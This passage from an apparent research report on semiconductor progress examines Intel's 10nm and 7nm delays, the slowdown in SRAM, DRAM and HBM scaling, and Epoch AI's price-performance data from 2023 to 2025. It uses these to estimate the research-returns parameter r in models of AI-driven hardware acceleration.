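| Forethought, after its numbered adjustments | *Takeoff speeds report* | about 4 | about 5 | 20% |
| *GATE*, labour | *Takeoff speeds report*, plus a ceiling | 5.2 without the ceiling | 2.4 | 41% |
| *GATE*, spending | *Takeoff speeds report*, plus a ceiling | 1.8 without the ceiling | 0.85 | not reached |
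| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | Bloom and colleagues | 5 | 5 | 20% |

Errors in the shared research data could shift all of these estimates together, but they would have to be enormous to bring r down to 1. Research would have had to grow as fast as GPU price-performance, which grew by 28% a year, or 88-fold, between 2006 and 2022. In Davidson's data, cumulative research grew 2.4-fold. The claim that automating a fifth of chip research would be enough is much more sensitive to these errors. If research had grown by 9% a year instead of 5.4%, the GPU estimate would fall to 3.1 and the share AI has to automate would rise to about a third.

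## What do Intel's 10nm and 7nm delays show?

Intel is one of dozens of firms in the research data behind the published estimates, and its record seems to contradict a high r. It was the most advanced chip manufacturer for decades, and Nintil notes that in the study's data it outspent all the listed equipment makers combined on research. Yet Intel brought its 10nm process into volume production about four years after the first target date, and then fell behind on 7nm.

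Engineers call such a generation a process node and name it in nanometres, although Intel (2021) acknowledges that the names stopped matching the transistor's gate length in 1997. Companies also use different names for similar nodes. McLellan (2021), in *Intel IDM 2.0*, treats Intel's 10nm as roughly equivalent to other manufacturers' 7nm, and Intel's 7nm as equivalent to their 5nm.

### How the dates slipped

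In September 2012, Intel's process architecture director, Mark Bohr, expected 10nm processors in 2015, according to CRN's *Intel Charts Course To 10nm Chips By 2015* (2012). Intel later moved the target to late 2016. In July 2015, it moved the target again, to the second half of 2017, as Howse and Smith (2015) report in *Tick Tock On The Rocks*. In *10 nm technology leadership*, a set of slides for investors, Mistry (2017) still described the process as "on track" for that date.

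Intel did make some 10nm chips at about that time, but its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, was too low for volume production. In the *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, postponed volume production to 2019. Intel (2019) announced in May that 10nm processors were shipping, and larger quantities followed in June. AnandTech (2021) reported that Intel did not process more 10nm than 14nm wafers until 2021.

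Intel promised to launch 7nm in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to Launch 7nm Process in 2021* (2019). In July 2020, Intel (2020) announced that 7nm yield was about twelve months behind its internal target and that products would arrive about six months late. Chief executive Bob Swan told analysts that Intel might use another company's factories, which Pressman (2020) called unprecedented in *Intel has fallen behind again on its next big chip manufacturing improvement*. By March 2021, the date for 7nm products had slipped to 2023.

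Four months later Intel renamed its nodes. The next version of 10nm became Intel 7, and the old 7nm became Intel 4. The new names are closer to those of competitors, but they can mislead anyone measuring progress, so estimates of r need to use measured densities instead. For example, Intel promised that Intel 7 would deliver 10–15% more performance per watt than the previous version of 10nm, a much smaller gain than a change from 10 to 7 suggests.

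Intel's newest process in production, 18A, has been less late than 10nm and 7nm. In 2021 Intel planned it for early 2025, and volume production began in the second half of 2025. In November 2026, Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* that 18A's yield had reached 70%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *英特尔CEO确认*, notes that Intel did not say whether this counts all chips that function or only those good enough to sell.

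Intel has also cut 18A's costs by 40%, but its manufacturing business still lost $1.9 billion (Hsiao 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Intel has released a nearly final design kit for the next node, 14A. It has not named a new outside customer for large volumes of 14A chips (Blackwood 2026, *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*).

### Why 10nm was so hard to make

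Intel wanted its 10nm process to fit 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, 2.7 times the 37.5 million at 14nm. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, said the company "bit off a little too much". He said that Intel had aimed for a 2.4-fold increase at 14nm, and that other manufacturers typically aimed for 1.5-fold to 2-fold.

The slides show how Intel planned to achieve the extra density. Intel reduced the height of a standard block of circuitry to 0.68 of its former value and the spacing between transistor gates to 0.77. Together these cut the area to 0.53, making the chip 1.9 times as dense. Two layout changes provided the rest. Removing a spacer between neighbouring blocks saved about 20% of the area, and placing electrical contacts directly on top of the working part of a transistor, instead of beside it, saved another 10%. Without these two changes, Intel's target would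 have been within the range Krzanich gave for its competitors.

Intel meant the larger step to make up for a slower schedule. Nodes were arriving more than two years apart, so each had to increase density by more to maintain the old rate of growth. Mistry also argued that repeated patterning made each wafer more expensive, and that greater density was needed to recover the cost.

Patterning is the step that prints a circuit on a wafer with light. The machines Intel used could print lines no closer than about 80nm apart in one exposure, but the finest wires in its 10nm chips were 36nm apart. Engineers get around this limit by coating both sides of each printed line and then removing the original, which doubles the number of lines. Doing this twice quadruples it. Each round adds coating, etching and cleaning steps, and Krzanich said some features needed as many as six layers of patterning.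 Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light can print such fine lines with far fewer steps, but Intel had designed 10nm without it. In 2012, Bohr had judged that quadruple patterning was "still economical" (Merritt, 2012, *Intel sees quad-patterned path to 10 nm chips*).

Extra steps lower a chip's overall yield because the yields of the individual steps multiply. Suppose a chip goes through 100 difficult steps, each of which leaves 99.5% of chips unharmed. The overall yield is 0.995^100, or 61%. If repeated patterning raises the number of steps to 200, the yield drops to 37%, even though each step is as reliable as before. To get back to 61%, engineers would have to halve the failure rate of every step.

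A low yield can cancel the benefit of smaller transistors. Suppose the old process has a yield of 90%, while the new one fits 2.7 times as many chips on a wafer but has a yield of 37%. The new wafer then contains only 1.1 times as many working chips as the old one, and it costs more to make.

Intel made other changes at the same time, including using cobalt instead of copper for the thinnest wires and adopting a contact layout that left less room for error. Krzanich blamed the defects on patterning, so it is unclear how much the new metal and layout contributed.

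Krzanich predicted in 2018 that the 7nm process would avoid the problems of 10nm, because it would use EUV and return to a 2.4-fold increase in density. But Intel had designed 7nm while EUV machines were still unreliable, so it used them for as few layers as possible. Pat Gelsinger, who became chief executive in 2021, said this had made the process more complex. The 10nm delay then held up 7nm, and by the time Intel was ready, EUV had matured and the design was out of date. Intel simplified the process and more than doubled its use of EUV.

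### TSMC and Samsung under the same physics

The table compares equivalent nodes. Densities are for the most tightly packed circuits, and those for TSMC and Samsung are third-party estimates. The figure for Intel 4 is a forecast reported by SiliconANGLE (2021).

| | Volume production | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 10nm | June 2019 | 101 |
| TSMC 7nm | April 2018 | about 91 |
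| Samsung 7nm | late 2018 | about 95 |
| Intel 7nm, renamed Intel 4 | 2023 (first products) | 200–250 (forecast) |
| TSMC 5nm | 2020 | 171 |
| Samsung 5nm | 2020 | about 127 |

TSMC reached the equivalent of Intel's 10nm node a year before Intel did, and the equivalent of Intel's 7nm about three years before. The finest wires in TSMC's 7nm process, the equivalent of Intel's 10nm, were 40nm apart instead of 36nm, just wide enough to print with double patterning instead of quadruple. This made the process about a tenth less dense than Intel's, but TSMC could manufacture it. TSMC had also first introduced a 10nm process with about half the density of Intel's 10nm, so it reached 7nm in two moderate steps instead of the one large step Intel attempted. EUV does not explain TSMC's lead at 7nm, because the first version of that process did not use it.

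Samsung used EUV from the start at 7nm. Two companies therefore reached nearly the same density as Intel before Intel did, using different methods. This is strong evidence that Intel mostly caused its own delay.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger*, Gelsinger says that Intel "screwed up" the move from 14nm to 10nm. TSMC can keep old factories busy with orders for older chips, but Intel mainly made its own processors and had little use for old equipment. It therefore tried to reuse its machines from one node to the next, and its engineers, who already knew how to do quadruple patterning, saw little need for EUV.

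A shortage of money is a less likely cause of the delays, since Intel's research budget in 2022 was about three times TSMC's. Intel's budget also pays for designing processors, which TSMC does not do, and neither company's total shows how much went into manufacturing technology. TSMC still took the lead with a much smaller budget, though it could also draw on its toolmakers' research and its customers' experience.

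### Fewer firms at the leading node

Making smaller transistors became harder for everyone. Intel's 14nm process was also late. Transistors in TSMC's and Samsung's 20nm nodes leaked current, and many customers waited for the next node. When Intel had 10nm in production, its finance chief said it would be less profitable than either 14nm or 22nm (Cutress 2020, *Intel CFO*). More recently, another Intel finance chief said defects in 14A were falling at a rate the company had not seen since 22nm (Tom's Hardware, *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*), which suggests that the nodes in between were all difficult.

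The rising cost drove most manufacturers out. In the early 2000s more than twenty companies made chips at the leading node. By 2018 only Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries were still trying, and GlobalFoundries gave up on 7nm that year, shortly after Electronic Design had reported that it was ready for volume production. Gelsinger says GlobalFoundries could not afford the move to EUV.

The exits could have happened even if r is high. Even when r is 5, the cost of developing a node can rise faster than sales, so that fewer companies can pay for one. But the exits change how we should read figures for single companies. If total research effort doubles while the number of companies sharing it falls from twenty to three, effort per company rises 13-fold. Much of the early research was also duplication, since twenty companies were each developing a similar process. The exits therefore help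 explain the low r of 2.6 for Intel alone.

### What a forecaster would have concluded from Intel alone

According to Mistry's figures, the density of Intel's chips rose from 3.3 million transistors per square millimetre at 45nm in 2007 to 37.5 million at 14nm in 2014. That is growth of 35% a year, the same rate that Bloom and colleagues assumed for transistor counts. The next step, to 100.8 million at 10nm, took nearly five years, so growth fell to 21% a year.

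Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* put the growth of Intel's research spending at 3% in early 2018, about as fast as graduate wages had been rising, so its research effort was hardly growing by then. If that was typical of the period, dividing 21% by the near-zero growth in effort would give an enormous r in the middle of Intel's worst failure. The ratio of growth rates is meaningless over such a short, irregular stretch.

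It makes more sense to put constant effort into the equation for progress. With λ at 1 and density growing by 35% a year at the start, the solution is

(H / starting H)^β = 1 + 0.35 × β × t

where t is the time in years. The 2.7-fold increase then takes 3.1 years if r is 5 and 4.8 years if r is 1. Since Intel took nearly five years, a forecaster who looked only at Intel would have put r at about 1, right at the self-acceleration threshold.

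When TSMC is included, density at the frontier kept growing at close to its long-run average despite Intel's delays. The densest process in volume production was Intel's 14nm in late 2014, with 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre, and TSMC's 5nm in the spring of 2020, with 171 million. That is an increase of about 27% a year. If the industry's research effort kept growing by the assumed 7% a year, r for density was just under 4, compared with 4.2 before 2014. The published densities are imprecise, but an error of 20% in one of them would change r by only about 0.5.

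Intel's delays were the largest manufacturing failure in the industry's recent history, but they barely show in the density record because another company took over the lead. This record is weaker evidence about cost, since a transistor can get smaller without getting much cheaper. An estimate of r should also count Intel's unsuccessful research as an input, alongside TSMC's budget, because it was part of what the industry spent to find out which approach worked.

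The industry was fortunate that manufacturers made different choices. If TSMC had also aimed for a 2.7-fold density increase with quadruple patterning, chips for AI might have stayed near the density of Intel's 14nm for another year or more. With only three companies left, one bad decision could now slow the whole field. An average over decades with many competitors does not include that risk.

More researchers might not have rescued 10nm once the design was fixed. Krzanich said in April 2018 that Intel understood its yield problems and had worked out improvements, but that these would "take time to implement and qualify". Volume production was still more than a year away. Better judgement would have helped most several years earlier, when Intel chose its density target and decided not to use EUV.

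## Do memory chips improve as fast as processors?

Intel's delays concerned logic, the transistors that do a chip's calculations. An AI chip also needs memory to hold the numbers it works on. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and logic only 13%. Memory once improved at least as fast as logic, but has improved much more slowly since about 2010. An r estimated from transistor counts may therefore overstate how quickly AI computing gets cheaper.

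### Where an AI system keeps its data

The fastest memory is SRAM (static random-access memory), which sits on the processor. It usually needs six transistors for each bit, so it takes up a lot of expensive silicon. In *The Memory Wall*, Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) estimate that SRAM costs more than 100 times as much per byte as DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the main memory of most computers. DRAM uses one transistor and one capacitor, a tiny store of electric charge, for each bit.

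High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies, or pieces of silicon, beside the processor. Thousands of short connections let it deliver data much faster than ordinary DRAM. Flash, the memory in solid-state drives, is slower than DRAM and wears out with repeated writing, but it is cheap and keeps its contents without power.

To run a large language model, a developer loads the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, into HBM. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip moves parameters from HBM to SRAM, where the logic can use them. It also reads the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from all earlier tokens.

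### Why SRAM cells stopped shrinking

For decades, SRAM cells shrank along with the transistors in them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*, an engineer at the design-software company Cadence says that each process node from 65nm to 5nm raised SRAM density by 50–100%. With a new node every two years, that is 20–35% a year. At the 2nm node, the gain is below 15%.

TSMC's densest SRAM cell measured 0.021 square micrometres at 5nm. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), one version of TSMC's 3nm process shrank the cell by 5% and the other did not shrink it, although both could fit at least 1.6 times as many transistors on a chip. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported that the 2nm cell would measure 0.0175 square micrometres. But LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (2025) reports that TSMC's own conference paper gave 0.021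 again. TSMC still fitted about 10% more SRAM into the same area at 2nm by connecting more cells to each shared wire, which saved on the circuitry around them. A 10% gain between 2020 and 2025 is about 2% a year.

The cell stopped shrinking because its transistors have to be closely matched. The transistors that give access to the cell must overpower the ones that store the bit during a write, but not during a read. In very small transistors, random differences are large enough to upset this balance. Logic circuits tolerate these differences better because each stage restores the signal to a clean 0 or 1, as Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Future of Memory*.

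SRAM therefore takes up a growing share of each chip. WikiChip Fuse works this out for an imaginary chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The SRAM takes up 18% of the chip's area at 16nm, 22% at 5nm and nearly 30% at 3nm.

### Why DRAM stopped getting much cheaper

DRAM used to set the pace for the whole industry. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) quotes a standard textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, according to which the capacity of a new DRAM chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, or 46% a year. From 1998 it doubled every two years, or 35% a year.

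*Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 58 manufacturer datasheets, finds somewhat lower rates. It reports that capacity per chip grew 34% a year from 1970 to 2000 and 28% a year from 2000 to 2020, with most of the slowdown after 2010. The delay before a chip starts to deliver data has improved much more slowly, by 2.7% a year before 2000 and 0.8% a year since.

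Memory chip density grew more slowly still in the last decade. Ma and Patterson (2026) note in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that 8-gigabit dies appeared in 2014 and that quadrupling this capacity will take more than ten years, which means growth of less than 14% a year. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, say density only doubled in a decade, or grew 7% a year.

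The main obstacle is the capacitor, which has to hold about 40,000 electrons because the wire that carries the charge away dilutes the signal about fivefold before an amplifier can detect it. A narrower capacitor can hold the same charge only if it is taller. Today's capacitors are about 1,000nm tall and a few tens of nanometres wide, and etching such deep, straight holes close together is slow and expensive. The amplifiers also have to shrink, which makes them less sensitive just as the signal gets weaker. Manufacturers have nevertheless kept shrinking memory cells, and *NOVA* (2026) reports that a node with features of about 11.3nm is in mass production.

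However, Dayo and colleagues argue that new nodes now shrink the DRAM cell without lowering its cost. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, DRAM's inflation-adjusted price fell by 36% a year from 1957 to 2018 (a continuous rate of 45%). From 2010 onwards, the continuous rate was only 12–16%, depending on the dataset.

Other sources disagree about the recent trend. Shim, Mohr and Levis (2026), in *The Kernel's Write*, say that cost per bit has been flat for more than a decade. Patel and colleagues partly support this, since the most common DRAM chip cost about $3 per gigabyte when it came out around 2016 and again in 2024. But Ma and Patterson find that the price of one standard type fell by 46% between 2022 and 2025. DRAM prices swing so widely that the trend can look flat or falling depending on which first and last years are chosen.

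### Stacking instead of shrinking

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoids part of the problem by using more DRAM dies. Ma and Patterson list six generations of HBM. Most AI chips in use in 2026 have HBM3 or HBM3E, and the newest have HBM4.

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Largest stack (GB) | Nvidia chips that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100 |
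| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | Blackwell |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | Rubin |

Bandwidth, the amount of data a stack can deliver each second, rose 16-fold in 13 years, or 21% a year. Capacity also rose 16-fold, but only a factor of four came from denser dies. The other factor of four came from stacking 16 dies instead of four. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) reports that some products exceed the standard, such as a Samsung HBM4 stack that reaches 3,300 GB/s.

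A taller stack needs more silicon and is harder to assemble. Each HBM die is also about twice the size of an ordinary DRAM die with the same capacity, because the vertical wires take up space. Patel and colleagues estimate that HBM costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. According to Ma and Patterson, HBM's prices per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. Their source is a 2024 Citi report, so the last part of that rise must be a forecast. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) says that on the industry's roadmap, density stops rising beyond 20 dies per stack.

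Flash makers found a cheaper way to stack memory. They build hundreds of layers of cells on a single die and etch holes through many layers at once, so the layers share much of the cost. Ma and Patterson say that flash capacity still doubles every three years, or 23% a year. A 332-layer chip from SanDisk and Kioxia stores 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre, more than 80 times as much as some recent DRAM for phones. But deeper holes are harder to etch, so the companies build this chip in three separate sections, which adds steps. The cost trend for flash is hard to establish because Stanford's *Memory Prices*, an online collection of price data, has only four approximate values for flash between 2010 and 2016.

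### The price surge of 2025 and 2026

Memory has recently become far more expensive for reasons that have little to do with technology. TechSpot (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that prices rose by more than 400% between the start of 2024 and August 2026. AI companies wanted more memory than the factories could make. When density grows slowly, manufacturers can increase supply only by building more factories, which takes years.

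Shim and colleagues think the surge may end once suppliers expand, but they expect the cost of making a bit to stay level. Ma and Patterson likewise expect the longer trends to return, with HBM getting more expensive and ordinary DRAM cheaper.

At the pace of the 2010s, DRAM would need 10 to 13 years to become five times cheaper. A price series that ended in 2026 would therefore show no progress since the early 2010s, even though factories now make better DRAM. Estimates of r should exclude the price surge, just as they should exclude a price collapse during a glut.

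### What is r for memory?

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 95% of the world's DRAM, but their total research budgets don't show how much they spent on any one kind of memory, because all three also make flash and Samsung makes many other products. As with Intel and TSMC, their budgets also overstate the growth of research across the industry, because they leave out the companies that have since stopped making DRAM, and there were more than twenty DRAM makers in the mid-1990s.

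A rough estimate has to assume that memory research grew as fast as chip research in general, so the table uses the same growth rates for research effort as the earlier comparison of chip measures.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Growth in research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM capacity per chip | 1970–2000 | 34% | 6.8% | 5.0 |
| DRAM capacity per chip | 2000–2020 | 28% | 6.8–10.5% | 2.6–4.1 |
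| DRAM density | about 2014–2024 | 7–14% | 7% (assumed) | 1.0–2.0 |
| DRAM per dollar | 1957–2018 | 45% | 6.8% | 6.6 |
| DRAM per dollar | 2010–2019 | 12–16% | 6.8–10.5% | 1.2–2.4 |
| SRAM density | 2020–2025 | 2% | 7% (assumed) | 0.3 |
| Flash capacity | recent | 23% | 7% (assumed) | 3.3 |
| HBM bandwidth per stack | 2013–2026 | 21% | 7% (assumed) | 3.0 |

Only the two rows for DRAM per dollar are directly comparable with the self-acceleration threshold of 1, because the others don't account for price. Accounting for price changes r most for HBM. Bandwidth per stack gives an r of 3.0, but bandwidth per dollar fell between 2023 and 2025, so r was negative by that measure.

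For DRAM, r was probably still above 1 in the 2010s if AI Impacts has the price trend right. For r to have been as low as 1, research effort on DRAM would have had to grow by 12–16% a year. Since graduate wages were also rising, budgets would have had to grow five- to sevenfold in ten years. If the cost per bit was instead flat, r was close to 0. The evidence doesn't settle which price trend is right, but in both cases r was far below its long-run figure of 6.6.

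### When the processor waits for memory

Slow progress in memory limits AI even when memory is affordable, because a processor can't calculate with numbers that have not arrived. If the chip reads data while it calculates, then roughly

time per step = the larger of (operations ÷ FLOP/s) and (bytes read ÷ bandwidth)

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a chip with eight standard-speed HBM4 stacks. Together the stacks deliver 16.4 terabytes a second, so reading the 100 gigabytes of parameters takes 6.1 milliseconds. The chip must read them all for each token, so it can generate at most 164 tokens a second for a single user. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 33 trillion operations a second at that speed. If the chip can perform 5,000 trillion, it uses less than 1% of its computing capacity. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore double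 the speed, but more FLOP/s wouldn't increase it.

Developers reduce this waste by serving many users at once. If 100 users share each reading of the parameters, the chip produces up to 100 times as many tokens. But the chip also has to read a separate key-value cache for each user, and this cache grows with the length of the text. Ma and Patterson point out that models put more strain on memory when they reason at length before answering. AIs researching hard problems would probably do a lot of this reasoning. Training and reading a prompt are less of a problem, because the chip can process many tokens together.

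Processor speed keeps growing faster than memory bandwidth. In the decade to 2022, the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, or 44% a year, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, or 28% a year. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Nvidia's B200 has 7 times the speed of the older A100 at 16-bit arithmetic but only 4 times the bandwidth. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that speed rose 60,000-fold over twenty years and bandwidth 100-fold. This gap is probably wider because the speed figure includes the switch to numbers with fewer bits.

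Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly per dollar than per chip. By Nvidia's specifications, the P100 reads its memory at 732 gigabytes a second and the GB300 at about 8,000, an 11-fold increase. But the GB300 costs more, so bandwidth per dollar only doubled in nine years. If research effort grew by 7% a year, r is 1.1 for bandwidth, compared with 5.7 for bit-operations on the same two chips.

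This comparison covers only two chips, and Nvidia's higher profit margin accounts for some of the rise in price. Still, it suggests that r may be close to the threshold for AI work that depends entirely on memory bandwidth. Most AI work also needs calculation, so its r should lie between the two figures.

### If logic gets cheaper and memory does not

The effect on cost is easier to calculate. Suppose memory makes up 40% of the cost of a system and never gets cheaper, while the cost of logic and everything else falls tenfold. The new cost is

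0.40 + 0.60/10 = 0.46

or 46% of the old one. The same money buys 2.2 times as many systems instead of ten times as many. Even if everything except memory were free, it would buy only 2.5 times as many. In the chip-technology loop, better logic could then do no more than multiply the number of AI researchers by 2.5, however high r was for logic.

If memory improves more slowly than logic, the overall rate of progress is an average of the two rates, weighted by their current shares of the cost. With logic improving by 35% a year and memory by 12%, a system in which memory is 40% of the cost initially improves by 26% a year. After ten years, memory makes up 87% of the cost and progress has slowed to 15% a year. With research effort growing by 7% a year, r for the whole system falls from 3.7 to 2.1, although neither technology has slowed down. If systems always need logic and memory in the same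 proportion, r for memory eventually determines whether the loop accelerates.

The 40% is only an illustration, and the real share depends on which costs we count. If logic made up 13% of a chip's component cost, as Epoch AI estimates, a tenfold fall in the price of logic would lower that cost by 12%. But AI companies also pay for Nvidia's profit, networks and buildings. Tom's Hardware (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that memory made up about 8% of the largest cloud companies' total spending in 2023 and 2024 and will reach 30% in 2026, partly because of the price surge.

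Estimates of r based on FLOP/s per dollar already include some of this effect, because the price of an AI chip includes its HBM. Subtracting the cost of memory would count it twice. But the estimates leave out the time the processor spends waiting for data.

### Can AI use less memory?

Engineers can change the proportion of logic to memory. When memory is expensive, they have a reason to design chips and AI models that need less of it. If they halved the memory in the example above, the cost would fall to 26% of its original level instead of 46%, and the same money would buy nearly four times as many systems as it did originally.

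AI developers can make models depend less on memory in several ways. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the space it takes up and the time needed to read it, though the number of bits can be halved only a few more times. Some models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which reduces reading but not storage. Diffusion models produce a whole block of text at once, then refine it in several passes. According to Ma and Patterson, diffusion requires more calculation but not more memory, which suits the way chips are improving.

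Chip designers can also trade capacity for speed. Groq built a processor that keeps its data in SRAM and reads it at about 80 terabytes a second, several times the bandwidth of a GPU. But each chip holds only hundreds of megabytes, so a 100-gigabyte model would need 200 chips at 500 megabytes each. Ma and Patterson report that Groq and Cerebras, another company that relied on SRAM, both had to add external DRAM as language models grew.

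So far, such savings have not reduced what developers spend on memory. Epoch AI finds that memory's share of chip costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. If developers could easily replace memory with logic, that share should have fallen as memory became relatively more expensive. But two years is a short time to redesign chips and models, and developers may have used the savings to run larger models on longer texts.

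Many of these savings come from research on AI models, not on chips. They should therefore count as software progress in a model like that of Davidson and colleagues, which has separate values of r for hardware and software. Better algorithms could keep the combined loop going even if r for memory hardware stayed low.

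## Did the AI investment boom after 2022 speed up chip progress?

The rush for AI hardware that drove up memory prices also provides a rare test of the equation for progress. Research effort grew so smoothly for decades that the record doesn't show how much faster chips improve when effort jumps. The money available jumped after 2022, with buyers' spending on AI chips rising from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's count in 2025 dollars. Nvidia doubled its research effort in two years. If extra research speeds up progress, chips' value for money should eventually improve faster than before, but there is no clear sign of this yet.

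### How fast AI chips improved before the boom

The growth rates below are year-on-year percentages, as Epoch AI publishes them, unless marked as continuous. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.1 years (39% a year) for GPUs used in machine learning and every 2.5 years (32% a year) for GPUs in general. Epoch AI later estimated growth of about 30% a year for the leading AI chips, counting the price of the server as well as the chips inside it. Its long-run figure was 37% a year until its dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), replaced that with 49% a year since 2023.

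*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using data on 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. Operations per dollar grew by 40.8% a year with 16-bit numbers and 31.3% with 32-bit numbers. The study did not adjust for inflation, and doing so would raise the 16-bit figure to about 44%. But the 16-bit figure also includes a one-time gain from switching to shorter numbers, because chips made before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits and the study uses their 32-bit speed instead.

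Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, fitted a trend to Epoch AI's hardware data and found that the cost of 16-bit computing falls by 30% a year, so a dollar buys 43% more each year. The result depends on the fit, since the two chips they give as examples, Nvidia's V100 from 2017 and B200 from 2024, imply a fall of only 28% a year.

Both these records include years from the boom, so neither provides a purely pre-boom baseline. Still, most estimates that hold the number format fixed are between 30% and 45%, and 37% is a reasonable middle value.

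### Epoch AI's measurement since 2023

In August 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total computing power of the chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant dollars, so chips that sold more count for more. Epoch AI measured computing power in bit-operations, which remove most of the gain from using shorter number formats.

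In those three years, the computing performance that the average dollar bought rose from 0.56 trillion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the GB200 and GB300.

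The 49% is higher than the old 37%, but the difference is not clear. The interval just includes 37%, and it may be too narrow because neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips and so are not independent. The estimate also depends on the method. Going from 0.56 to 1.4 trillion in two and three-quarter years is growth of 40% a year, but the fitted line is steeper because nearly all of the increase came in the second half.

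A three-year window is also short compared with the time between chip generations. The series begins with the H100, Nvidia's previous flagship, already on sale and ends with Blackwell making up most of the spending, so it covers a long wait followed by one large improvement. If it had ended in mid-2024, the same method would have suggested that progress had nearly stopped.

The best comparison uses the same measure before and after 2022. Epoch AI reports a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar from the P100 of 2016 to the GB300 of 2025, which is also 49% a year. We can split those nine years using its prices for the H100. Performance per dollar rose almost 13-fold from the P100 to the H100, or 48% a year, and 2.9-fold from the H100 to the GB300, or about 49% a year. These are only three chips, but they show no acceleration.

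### Shorter numbers, profit margins and chips priced at cost

The 49% still includes some gains from shorter numbers, which can raise a chip's score in bit-operations without better chip technology. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, the processor in the GB300, is 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, instead of the usual 2 times. This makes its score about 1.55 times what it would be at 8 bits. At 8 bits, the GB300 would offer slightly less performance per dollar than the older GB200.

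This matters because the GB300 accounted for more than half of the tracked spending at the end of 2025. The table shows the trend refitted to Epoch AI's published quarterly figures under different assumptions.

| Chips and method | Growth per year, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|
| All chips, as published | 49% |
| Nvidia's main chips only | 48% |
| All chips, with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed | 40% |
| Nvidia's main chips only, with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed | 35% |

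Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at cost, which makes them look cheap, but the second row shows that they hardly affect the trend. Most of the difference between 49% and 37% comes from the GB300's 4-bit circuits.

Profit margins are harder to separate out. Some of the measured progress is a price cut. Epoch AI assumes an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. With general inflation, the lower price made the same chip 25% better value by the end of the series.

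Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 73% in the fiscal year ending in January 2024, 75% the next year and 71% the year after that, according to *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) attributes the drop to the switch to Blackwell and to export rules that left Nvidia with chips it could not sell in China. Without the $4.5 billion Nvidia wrote off for those chips, the margin would have been 73%. It was back at 75% in the quarter ending in July 2026, according to a Nvidia filing (2026).

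These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, and margins on individual chips may have moved more. SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 above 85%. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* implies a margin of about 80% for the B200. If an H100 sold for $28,000 in 2024, as Epoch AI assumes, it would have cost at most $4,200 to make. The B200 does about 2.5 times as many bit-operations but costs at least 1.5 times as much to make. Performance per dollar of production cost therefore rose at most 1.7-fold in the two years between the generations, or 29% a year. Performance per dollar of purchase price rose 1.9-fold, or 38% a year.

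If these estimates are right, Nvidia's customers gained partly because Nvidia kept a smaller share of the price. The estimates are rough, and memory makes up nearly half of the B200's production cost, so the lower figure reflects expensive memory as well as the pace of chip design. But it does not suggest that the technology was improving unusually fast. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, likewise considers advanced Hopper chips (the H100's generation) "highly competitive" with Blackwell on price-performance.

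### Chips and prices in 2026

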